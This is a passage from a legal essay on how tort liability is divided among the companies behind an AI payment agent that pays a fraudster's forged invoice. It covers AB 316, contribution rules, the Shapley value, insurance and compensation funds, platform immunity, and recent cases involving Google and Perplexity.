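The $29,880 difference comes from the cap in the system provider's terms. Devlin's account of the English rule covers such a cap, because he said it did not matter to the victim whether the other wrongdoers had a good defence. Under several liability, however, any protection in one company's terms reduces the victim's compensation.

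Dana could recover even less in Texas, because a jury there can assign part of the responsibility to an unknown criminal. If it assigned 50% to the fraudster, 30% to the system provider and 20% to the payment company, Dana would receive $10,120.

Joint and several liability seems harsh on the payment company, which must pay for the whole loss although most of the fault was somebody else's. Lord Hoffmann defended the rule in *Barker*, where he saw no reason to reduce what a company owes for harm it actually caused just because someone else caused it too. His argument is convincing here because the payment company could have prevented the entire loss by leaving its name check on. The company can also seek contribution from the system provider, though it may not get it.

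The rule does encourage claimants to sue rich companies. A payment company with a small share of the blame may face the whole claim because it is easy to find and able to pay. That risk gives it a reason to be careful about which agents it serves, but also to turn away small developers whose mistakes it might have to pay for.

### What California's AB 316 changes

California's AB 316, passed in 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, seems at first to settle who is responsible for an agent. LASST relies on it against OpenAI. Its author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

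The law is short. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the AI cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The same section lets defendants present:

- any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability;
- evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *AB 316* (2025), found no example of a defendant successfully using the barred defence. It cites a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about $812.

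The remaining defences matter more. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding evidence on causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. The enacted text expressly allows evidence on all three. A company cannot defend itself by saying that its agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, which may have much the same effect in practice.

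It can also blame the other companies. In the version of Dana's case with two careless companies, the arguments might go like this:

- The payment company says the system provider should have noticed that the builder's account had changed.
- The system provider says the payment company should not have switched off its name check, and that the model was too trusting.
- The model developer says it told its customers to require approval for payments, and the system provider ignored the advice.

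None of them is blaming the AI. Each is presenting evidence about another "person or entity", as the law allows.

Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, criticises the law for not specifying which of several companies loses the defence. That part of the criticism seems mistaken, because the law's wording denies the defence to any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI. But Srinivasan is right that the law does not divide responsibility among the companies, and Yao makes the same point. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) argues that existing law can deal with most harm from AI, but lists "who owes what share when many hands build one system" as one of four remaining gaps.

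How much this blame-shifting hurts a victim depends on the kind of loss. Dana's loss is economic, so California's joint and several rule would still let her collect all of it from the payment company. The company could avoid liability only by showing that it had been careful or that its failure had made no difference. Someone whose medical records an agent had leaked might mainly claim for distress, and each company owes only its own share of those damages. Any blame that one company shifted onto another would then reduce what the victim could collect from the first.

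Srinivasan suggests that legislators could choose between joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. Of the three, the presumption would most help Dana decide whom to sue. But that developer's terms limit her claim to $120, so the presumption would be of little use to her unless the law also overrode the cap.

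### The same payment with no careless company

Now suppose that every company took reasonable care. The fraudster had broken into the builder's email account and sent the forged invoice from it. The system provider had tested its assistant against forged invoices, and the assistant asked Dana to approve the new bank account. The payment company compared the names, but the fraudster had opened the account under a name almost identical to the builder's. Dana recognised the name and approved the request.

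She has still lost $50,000, and the only tortfeasor is the fraudster. *Landers* does not help her, because it applies only to wrongful acts. *Summers* and *Fairchild* do not help either, because they relax the proof of who caused the harm but still require each defendant to have breached a duty. AB 316 makes no difference, because the companies do not need to blame the AI if they can show that they were careful.

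How often a victim bears the whole loss depends largely on what courts expect from the system provider, the company that assembles the agent. If they require it to test combinations of tools as well as each tool separately, it will turn out to have been careless in some cases where no one seemed to be at fault. The provider could object that there are too many combinations to test. An assistant with 20 tools can use three different ones in 6,840 different orders, and many agents can reach far more than 20. But only 342 of those sequences end with the payment tool, and a court could reasonably expect the provider to concentrate on these because they can send a customer's money to the wrong person. If the provider had tested them and the forged invoice still got through, Dana would bear the whole loss.

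## Dividing the loss: shares, insolvency and uninsured risk

Dana's own mistakes can reduce her compensation, and so can a company's empty bank account. Suppose that she and three companies were all careless, and that any one of them could have stopped the $50,000 payment:

- The system provider released the assistant without an approval step.
- The payment company switched off its name check.
- The mail company ignored a failed check on the sender's identity.
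- Dana forgot that the builder had phoned to warn her about forged invoices.

Suppose a court assigns 50% of the fault to the system provider, 30% to the payment company, 10% to the mail company and 10% to Dana. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that consumer law overrides the liability caps in the companies' terms.

In most places Dana would lose only her own 10%, which leaves a claim for $45,000. But Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, counts four American states and the District of Columbia where a claimant who was even 1% at fault recovers nothing. In another 33 states, Dana would recover nothing if her share of the fault reached 50% or 51%, depending on the state.

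### When one company cannot pay

If all three companies can pay, Dana receives $45,000 whichever rule applies. The rules give different results if the payment company is insolvent and uninsured, so nobody can collect its $15,000.

| Rule | Dana collects | System provider bears | Mail company bears | Dana bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $30,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $45,000 | $37,500 | $7,500 | $5,000 |
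| Reallocation among everyone at fault | $42,857 | $35,714 | $7,143 | $7,143 |

Under several liability, Dana bears the whole shortfall. Under joint and several liability, she could collect all $45,000 from the mail company, which would then claim contribution from the system provider. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists American cases and statutes on dividing an insolvent company's share, most of which divide it in proportion to fault. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), for example, a California appeal court raised shares of 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. By the same method, the mail company would recover $37,500 and bear $7,500. If the court split the shortfall equally instead, the mail company would bear $12,500.

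Reallocation, the rule in the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law from 1977, spreads the shortfall over Dana too. The remaining fault adds up to 70%, so Dana bears 10/70 of the loss. This seems fairer than joint and several liability, because Dana and the mail company were equally careless and bear the same amount. Reallocation costs Dana only $2,143 more than joint and several liability, whereas several liability costs her at least $12,857 more than either.

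Like insolvency, a liability cap can cause contribution to fail. Suppose the system provider's $120 cap is valid after all and the mail company has no cap. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 limits a contribution claim to the amount of the cap. The mail company could therefore pay Dana $45,000, recover $120 from the system provider and bear the remaining $44,880, although it was only 10% at fault.

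### Which rules make companies careful

Companies can predict some of these results, so the rule may affect how careful they are. For negligence, however, *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) concludes that if courts set the standard of care correctly, the way they divide damages between careless companies has little effect on how careful companies are. *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty* (Golding, 1982) sets out a proof.

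In a simple example, the system provider's approval step and the payment company's name check each cost $24,000 a year. Customers can expect to lose $100,000 a year if neither company takes its precaution, $50,000 if one does and $10,000 if both do. The total cost of precautions and expected losses is lowest, at $58,000 a year, when both companies take their precautions.

If the payment company is careful, a careless system provider would owe the whole $50,000, so it would rather spend $24,000 on care. If both are careless, at least one of them owes $50,000 or more, however a court splits the $100,000. That company would save money by taking care. The other would then be the only careless one, and it would save money by taking care too. The argument holds even if the law allows no contribution and the victim chooses whom to sue.

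The case for contribution depends on courts being able to recognise carelessness. Golding shows that when companies know more than the courts do, a rule with contribution can work better than one without it, because a court can adjust each company's share to how careful that company seems to have been. This is a good argument for contribution in agent cases, where the companies hold the test results and logs.

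Several liability can weaken the incentive to take care. Kornhauser and Revesz analysed how different ways of dividing damages affect care in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989), and summarised the argument in *Joint Tortfeasors* (1998) with the example of two firms that dump waste in one landfill. If each firm pays only in proportion to its waste, a careless firm escapes part of the damage it adds, because nobody pays the careful firm's share. Courts that divide damages by fault usually avoid this because they assign no share to a careful company. But the problem returns where, as in Texas, a jury can assign fault to the fraudster. If it assigned the fraudster 60% of the fault, a careless payment company would owe $20,000 of the $50,000, so skipping the $24,000 name check would be cheaper.

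Strict liability has a similar weakness when companies split the loss in fixed shares. Suppose both companies in the example take care and each pays half of the remaining $10,000. If one drops its precaution, it saves $24,000, but its share of the loss rises by only $20,000 because the other company pays half of the increase.

#### Small companies and the domino effect

All this assumes that companies can pay. The economist Steven Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem* analyses what happens when they can't. A company with $5,000 in assets can lose no more than $5,000, so it has too little reason to prevent a $50,000 loss. Many tool providers could be in this position, because a single developer can publish a tool that thousands of agents use. A large company might also put a risky tool in a subsidiary with few assets.

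Under joint and several liability, companies with more money bear the risk that another liable company can't pay its share. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* gives this as one reason for the rule, because one wrongdoer can act as another's insurer. The rule also gives a system provider a reason to check its tool providers' finances before connecting them.

But the extra liability can also ruin a medium-sized company, and Kornhauser and Revesz show that the company may then stop being careful, which they call a "domino" effect. Suppose an insolvent payment company and a system provider are both strictly liable for a fraud that will cost customers $1 million. The system provider can reduce the loss to $400,000 by limiting payments to new accounts.

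| System provider's assets | Cost of the limits | Joint and several liability | Several liability, half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $100,000 | No limits: the company is ruined either way | Sets limits: it pays $300,000 in all and survives |
| $2 million | $350,000 | Sets limits: it pays $750,000 in all, not $1 million | No limits: they would raise its total from $500,000 to $550,000 |

In both rows the limits are worth having because they prevent $600,000 of losses. Joint and several liability gives the right incentive to the richer company, and several liability gives it to the poorer one. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that neither rule is always better. For agents, this favours joint and several liability where the system provider is a large company, and requiring insurance where it is small.

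#### Why joint liability can prevent a settlement

The liability rule also affects whether victims settle. Kornhauser and Revesz consider a $100 claim against two companies equally at fault, where the victim has an independent 50% chance of winning against each. Under several liability, she can expect to recover $50. Under joint and several liability, she collects the full $100 unless she loses both cases, so she can expect $75 and would settle for $37.50 from each company. But once one company has paid that, the other faces a 50% chance of owing the remaining $62.50, an expected loss of $31.25, so it refuses to pay $37.50.

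The obstacle disappears if the victim is certain to either win both cases or lose both. But Dana's claims depend on different facts, such as what the mail filter checked and whether the assistant needed an approval step. Joint and several liability would probably get her more money, though she might have to go to trial.

### The Shapley value: dividing a loss by what each lapse added

A percentage of fault mixes how badly a company behaved with how much difference its behaviour made. A method proposed by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953 can measure that difference separately. It adds the wrongdoers one at a time, records how much the loss rises with each, and repeats this for every possible order. A wrongdoer's share is the average rise in the loss when it is added.

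For example, suppose Dana's assistant pays the forged invoice in instalments of $20,000 and $30,000, and this time Dana was careful. The system provider failed to include an approval step, which would have stopped both payments. The two tool providers, the mail and payment companies, should each have sent an alert before the first instalment. Two alerts would have stopped both payments, but one would have stopped only the second. The loss is therefore $20,000 if the system provider and one tool provider lapse, and $50,000 if all three do. Without the system provider's lapse, there is no loss.

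| Order | System provider adds | Payment company adds | Mail company adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System, payment, mail | $0 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| System, mail, payment | $0 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Payment, system, mail | $20,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Mail, system, payment | $20,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Payment, mail, system | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Mail, payment, system | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
| **Average** | **$23,333** | **$13,333** | **$13,333** |

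The system provider pays the most because no money would have been misdirected without its lapse. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* applies the method to companies that fixed prices together and sets out conditions that make it attractive. For instance, companies whose participation had identical effects pay the same, and a company that made no difference pays nothing.

However, the method ignores blame. In the version with a single $50,000 payment, each company's lapse was necessary for the loss. The Shapley value would therefore divide Dana's $45,000 claim equally, at $15,000 each, even though the court considered the system provider five times as blameworthy as the mail company.

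*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) deals with this by giving each wrongdoer a weight. It argues that the weighted version matches a procedure in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, the companies would owe $25,000, $15,000 and $5,000, the same amounts as under the court's percentages. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) shows that weighted shares are also "acceptable judgments", which means that no group of wrongdoers has grounds to object to them.

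The number of orders grows quickly, from six for three companies to more than 3.6 million for ten. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) offers a shortcut for large networks, based on the paths along which somebody could have stopped a loss. Companies on many such paths, especially short ones, get a larger share of the liability, while a party that only suffers losses gets none.

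The harder problem is finding the numbers to use in calculating the Shapley value. A court would have to decide what Dana would have lost if the mail company had sent its alert and the payment company had not. Because an agent can act differently each time, an expert who repeated the task under those conditions would get a range of losses. The method may be most useful to companies that are negotiating contribution and already agree on what would have happened.

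### How mock jurors divide the fault

In many American cases, jurors set each party's share, and some may want to blame the agent itself. Since an agent cannot pay, Nguyen and colleagues tested who takes over its share.

They recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for research participants. All had at least a bachelor's degree. Each judged two of four invented cases with a $100,000 loss, including one in which an AI system deleted a shop's data from a shared server. The study had three stages:

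1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the AI company, the user and the AI system.
2. They learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned which liability rules applied and divided it a third time, while a calculator showed what each party would owe.

About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. In 73% of the answers that did so, the victim or the user took on at least some of that blame at the second stage, when participants divided the blame without the AI system. This figure probably overstates the shift, because it includes people who simply scaled up everyone's share. After allowing for that, 27% of the answers still moved extra blame to the victim or user. One participant first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. Without the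 AI system, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%.

The liability rules that Nguyen and colleagues tested made little difference. The rules were joint and several liability, a version of it that applies only to a company with at least 51% of the fault, and two rules that deny compensation to a victim who was partly to blame. None had a statistically significant effect alone. Combined, they made an outcome that favoured the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely. A few people seemed to aim for a threshold, though. One raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51% and justified this by assuming something about the company's promises that was not in the case.

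Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause an indivisible loss. They argue that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault to make a rich company pay. The data give this some support, but the groups were small, and an effect of almost 15 points is still possible for the 51% rule. Participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate.

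The proposal has a bigger limitation for Dana. It protects a victim when blame moves to a user who can't pay, but Dana is both the user and the victim. If jurors raised her share from 10% to 25%, she could claim only $37,500, even under joint and several liability. The study also treats the AI's developer and deployer as one company and leaves the split between them to their contracts, so it can't show how jurors would divide fault among companies with no contract between them.

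### What insurance covers

If the payment company had insurance for its $15,000 share, Dana would collect $45,000 under all three rules. Compulsory insurance for tools that move money would therefore solve much of the insolvency problem, if insurers were willing to sell it.

Some insurers have been limiting their exposure to AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025 for several kinds of management and professional liability cover. An exclusion like Berkley's matters more to Dana, because general liability policies mainly cover injuries and damaged property, not misdirected money.

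Other insurers see a market, and in 2025 Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected. This could help if an update made an assistant less accurate, but Dana's assistant may have worked just as well as it did in tests. To cover her loss, a policy would have to include harm caused by combining services that each worked normally.

Such a policy is hard to price because insurers have few past losses to learn from. They also rely on claims being mostly independent, but one faulty model could misdirect thousands of customers' payments in the same week.

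### Would a compensation fund help?

Liability insurance pays only if the insured company is liable, so it would not help Dana if everyone had been careful. A no-fault fund could help in that case. Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes funds that would pay after checking only that a loss happened and that it falls into a category they cover.

The American vaccine injury programme, financed by a tax on each dose, works this way and has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. Hilbert notes that about 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. Paying without such a conclusion would be useful where nobody can establish what went wrong inside a model.

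Who can claim from a fund depends on the category of loss it covers. Haykel suggests a trial fund for financial agents that would cover unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount. Dana might not qualify, because she asked for the payment. A better category for her would be payments that an agent sends to the wrong person's account.

A small levy on each payment could finance such a fund. If agents made 100 million payments a year and 2,000 went to the wrong person, at an average loss of $10,000, the fund would need $20 million, or 20 cents a payment. If 10,000 went to the wrong person, the levy would have to be $1 a payment. Haykel recommends a federal reporting system for AI incidents, partly to supply the missing data.

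Haykel also warns that if membership is voluntary, the safest companies may leave to avoid paying for other companies' mistakes. A compulsory levy would prevent this. Companies might still spend less on safety if the fund pays for their errors, but a lower levy for companies with few errors would help. Users could also send money to a friend and falsely report a fraud, and making users bear a small part of each loss would help deter this.

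A fund can pay victims and still keep careless companies responsible. The American oil spill fund pays when the polluter cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. A similar fund could pay Dana within weeks and take over her claims against the companies. It could also combine thousands of small claims that no lawyer would take separately. If the companies had all been careful, the levy would cover the loss.

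This arrangement suits payments because their number and value are easy to check. It does not suit PocketOS's lost weekend or the document leak in Alice's case, because a fund would have to value each victim's loss, much as a court does.

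## Platform liability: marketplaces, hosts and directories of tools

Long before AI agents existed, websites published strangers' posts and marketplaces listed goods from merchants they might know only by an email address. American law gives websites broad immunity for what their users post. EU law protects a host until it learns that it is storing something illegal. Some American courts have treated a marketplace as the seller of other merchants' goods.

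Some of the companies behind an agent are in a similar position. A directory lists tools that other companies wrote, and a mail company stores messages that other people sent. The system provider is harder to classify, because its agent takes material from several companies and acts on it.

### Immunity for what other people write

A phone company is not liable for what its callers say, but a newspaper is liable for what it prints. According to Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability*, internet companies have long claimed to be whichever of the two suits them. In 1996 Congress protected them with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

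The immunity applies even after a platform has been warned. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an unknown user advertised T-shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received death threats and complained to AOL, but more adverts appeared. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his negligence claim even though AOL knew about the problem.

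However, courts have refused to apply Section 230 where the claim concerned something the company itself did:

- Roommates.com made people looking for a flatmate answer questions about sex, sexual orientation and children. An appeals court held in 2008 that the site had no immunity for those questions, because it had helped to create the allegedly discriminatory content.
- Snapchat had a filter that displayed the user's speed. Three young men died in a car crash shortly after one of them had used it at over 100 miles an hour. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two of them were allowed to sue over the filter's design.
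- Santa Monica banned rental websites from processing bookings for unlicensed homes. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), an appeals court held that processing a booking is not publishing.

Dana's payment company would get little help from Section 230, because sending money isn't publishing either. The mail company has a better defence, since a fraudster wrote the invoice. Dana could argue that her complaint is about a badly designed filter, not the message. The mail company would reply that deciding which messages to let through is what a publisher does, and it might well win.

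The system provider didn't write the invoice either, but its own software accepted the invoice, and the payment wasn't speech. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, have both said they don't think it covers generative AI, though a court does not have to agree.

### Protection until the host knows

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, a host is not liable for information it stores for a user as long as it does not know the information is illegal. If someone claims damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must promptly remove or block the material to keep this protection. Article 8 prevents governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store.

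Article 16 requires hosts to give people an easy electronic way to report illegal content. A proper notice explains why the content is illegal and gives its exact location, usually a web address. The notice counts as giving the host knowledge of the illegal content only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

Article 30 applies to marketplaces where consumers can make contracts with traders. Before a trader may sell there, the marketplace must collect the trader's name, address, identity document, payment account and any registration number, and make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable. These checks are a lighter version of those a bank must make on a new customer. The marketplace must also give consumers the trader's contact details. Marketplaces run by small companies are exempt.

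An app store that sells tools to consumers would have to make these checks, but a free list of links probably would not. Dana would learn from the checks who runs her payment tool, but they would not help her find the fraudster, who never sold anything in the directory.

A user who loses money because a platform broke one of the Act's rules can claim compensation under Article 54. For example, if a tool's maker disappeared with a customer's money, the customer might sue the directory for never checking who had listed the tool.

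### When a marketplace counts as the seller

Heather Oberdorf bought a dog collar on Amazon from a merchant called The Furry Gang. A ring on the collar broke while she was walking her dog, and the leash sprang back and blinded her in one eye. Neither she nor Amazon could find the merchant.

In *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019), a federal appeals court held that Amazon was a seller under Pennsylvania law and so could be strictly liable for a defective product. The court reasoned that nobody else was available to compensate the injured buyer, and that Amazon could remove dangerous products and spread the cost of injuries over its fees. It also held that Section 230 barred claims that Amazon should have published a warning, but not claims about Amazon's part in the sale. The decision did not stand, because the full court agreed to rehear the case. It asked Pennsylvania's highest court for its view,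 but the parties settled before the state court answered.

*Bolger v. Amazon* (2020) had more lasting effects. A replacement laptop battery exploded and burned Angela Bolger. The merchant was in Hong Kong, but Amazon had taken her payment, stored the battery and sent it in an Amazon box. A California appeal court held Amazon strictly liable because it had played a large part in getting the battery to her.

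The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), after a toddler swallowed the battery from a remote control. Here too, Amazon had stored and shipped the product, but the court read the state's product liability statute as covering only companies that had held legal title to it, and Amazon never had.

In July 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided that Amazon was a "distributor" of more than 400,000 dangerous items that other merchants had sold through its warehouses. The items included carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm. In January 2025 the commission ordered Amazon to notify buyers and give refunds, and Amazon challenged the order in court. Such an order can remove a dangerous product from people's homes, but it does not compensate anyone who has been hurt.

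Under *Bolger*, a directory that runs the tools itself, charges the customer and keeps a commission looks much more like Amazon in the battery sale than a directory that only links to tools on other companies' computers, since the latter has little control over them. Both would probably escape liability under the Texas test, because nobody acquires title to a tool that runs as an online service.

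Dana would not recover her money even under the California rule, because strict product liability generally covers injuries and damaged property, not a misdirected payment. The EU's revised product liability rules can also apply to some online platforms but have a similar limit.

### Services that wrongdoers use

Dana might also say that the mail and payment companies helped the fraudster. Two Supreme Court decisions make that argument very difficult.

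In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of Islamic State. The family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting terrorism, because the group had used their services to recruit and the companies knew it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else and had not consciously taken part in the attack. The court said its answer might differ if a company provided a routine service in an unusual way.

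The second case concerned Cox, an internet provider. In two years Cox received at least 163,148 notices that subscribers were infringing copyright, but it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion. In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that liability cannot rest only on "knowledge of infringement and insufficient action to prevent it", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026).

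Under *Cox v. Sony Music*, a service provider is contributorily liable for a user's copyright infringement only if it intended the infringement. Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* explains that a copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the majority "unnecessarily limits secondary liability". In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, the Congressional Research Service expects that copyright owners will also find it harder to hold AI companies and e-commerce sites liable for their users' infringement.

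A tool whose only use was to forge invoices would fail even the *Cox* test. Dana's mail and payment tools are highly general-purpose, so the companies that provide them are not the fraudster's accomplices.

But both decisions concern liability for someone else's wrong, whereas the payment company itself switched off the name check. Dana's negligence claim does not require that the company intended the fraud or even knew about it. A court that applied *Cox* to this claim would be confusing liability for one's own wrong with liability for someone else's, although defendants will no doubt argue that *Cox* applies.

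### Directories, hosts and system providers compared

Suppose an anonymous developer puts a fake registry tool in a directory. The tool confirms that any company is genuine, and Dana's assistant uses it. Section 230 would protect the directory from liability for the description the developer wrote, but probably not for a "verified" badge that the directory had awarded. In the EU, the directory would be protected until somebody reported the tool, and would then have to remove it. A court that followed *Bolger* would look at how much the directory did beyond listing the tool.

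| Supplier | Section 230 | Digital Services Act | Liability as a seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory that lists tools | Covers descriptions by tool makers; not its own endorsements | Protected until it knows; must check traders if consumers buy tools there | Possible in California if it also runs the tool and takes payment; unlikely in Texas |
| Tool provider that hosts others' data, such as the mail company | Covers the messages; uncertain for the design of its filters | Protected until it knows that a message is illegal | Unlikely, since it does not sell the messages |
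| System provider that chooses and combines tools | Doubtful for the agent's own conclusions; no help with payments | Doubtful if the agent's output counts as the provider's own | The closest to a seller, because it offers the whole product under its own name |

These rules mostly protect a company from liability for what others supplied. A system provider may still argue that its agent only passed on what the tools returned. A German court considered a similar argument from Google in 2026.

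### Whose statement is a combination?

In January 2026, a user searched Google for the German publisher Verlagshaus24 and *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a word Google's search box had suggested. Google's AI summary described the publisher as a scam, linked it to companies accused of running subscription traps, and advised readers not to pay unjustified claims. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

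The publisher and a related company complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process a complaint sent to that address, so they also used its online form. A search eight days later still produced similar text, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

On 28 May a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It treated the summaries as Google's own statements, so Article 6 of the Digital Services Act did not protect the company. The court gave several reasons:

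- The summary had its own wording and structure, and began by agreeing with the question.
- It contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The court gave this the most weight.
- Google could have compared the summary with its sources without contacting anyone, whereas a search engine cannot investigate every page it links to.
- The publishers had nobody else to sue. The websites had never made the false claims, which existed only in the combination.

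Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a false statement is not harmless just because a reader could have checked it.

The problem of having nobody else to sue extends well beyond search. Someone harmed by an agent may find that every tool returned accurate information and only the combination was wrong. If the company that combined the information could call itself a mere host, no one would be accountable.

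The point the court weighed most heavily fits Dana's case less well, because the wrong account number came straight from the forged invoice. The system provider could say that the false statement was the fraudster's. Dana would have to rely on what the assistant added, which was the inference from the company's registration.

The remedy is also limited. Under German law, a court can order someone to stop this kind of violation without proof of fault, but damages normally require fault. An order barring the assistant from paying that account again would not compensate Dana for the earlier payment.

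Other German courts have not all agreed. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports the court's view that users understand such a summary as material from other people's websites, for which Google only supplies the technical framework. A Frankfurt court accepted liability for AI output only in principle, and dismissed the case because the summary turned out not to be false. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, therefore overstates the agreement by describing rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich as converging on such liability. The losing side in Hamm can appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the disagreement.

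The law firm Grünecker thinks the Berlin approach better reflects how AI search works, but the approach is less convincing for an agent that spends money. Google's users can see the links, whereas Dana never saw the invoice. If the assistant had shown her the invoice and asked before paying, it would be much easier to argue that it was passing on someone else's information.

Liability for every wrong summary could be expensive. Schneier on Security estimates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on five trillion searches a year and an error rate of about 10%. The figure is too high unless every search produces a summary, and most errors hurt nobody. The essay accepts that some AI products may not survive such liability, arguing that the law has no duty to accommodate untrustworthy systems.

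### May a company refuse to serve an agent?

A company that might be liable for what an agent does with its service may prefer to keep the agent out. Amazon tried this with the Assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. When a user asks, the Assistant logs in to the user's Amazon account, compares products and makes purchases.

Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products would not be welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon also alleged that Perplexity had ignored several demands to stop and had sent private account information to its own servers, Ballard Spahr (2026) reports. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and California's computer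 crime statute.

On 9 March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, ordered Perplexity to stop while the case went on. She held that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if it had the customer's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The appeals court suspended the order before it took effect and overturned it on 4 August.

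The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without permission. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an agent. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision and stresses that it is narrow. The judges expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does.

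Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The panel had sent the case back to the trial court, so Amazon can still pursue it, but Perplexity may keep shopping in the meantime.

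*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) concludes that websites now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". This goes too far, because the court considered only two statutes, at a preliminary stage and on one set of facts. The court also noted that Amazon can still restrict its own users through its terms of service. Amazon could therefore close the account of a customer who sends an agent, or perhaps sue her for breach of contract. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the case alongside McCarthy, points out that this leaves users exposed.

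The court interpreted a single verb in a criminal statute and did not address tort claims. Dana's system provider might still cite the ruling to argue that Dana paid the fraudster, just as the user is the one who accesses Amazon. But even if the system is only a tool, its provider could be liable for a defect in it, as a hammer's maker can be if the head flies off.

Another American court has put more of the responsibility on the supplier. Job applicants accuse the software company Workday of discrimination, and a judge let them argue that its screening software acted as the agent, in the legal sense, of the employers using it. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) notes that Workday could then be liable as well as its customers.

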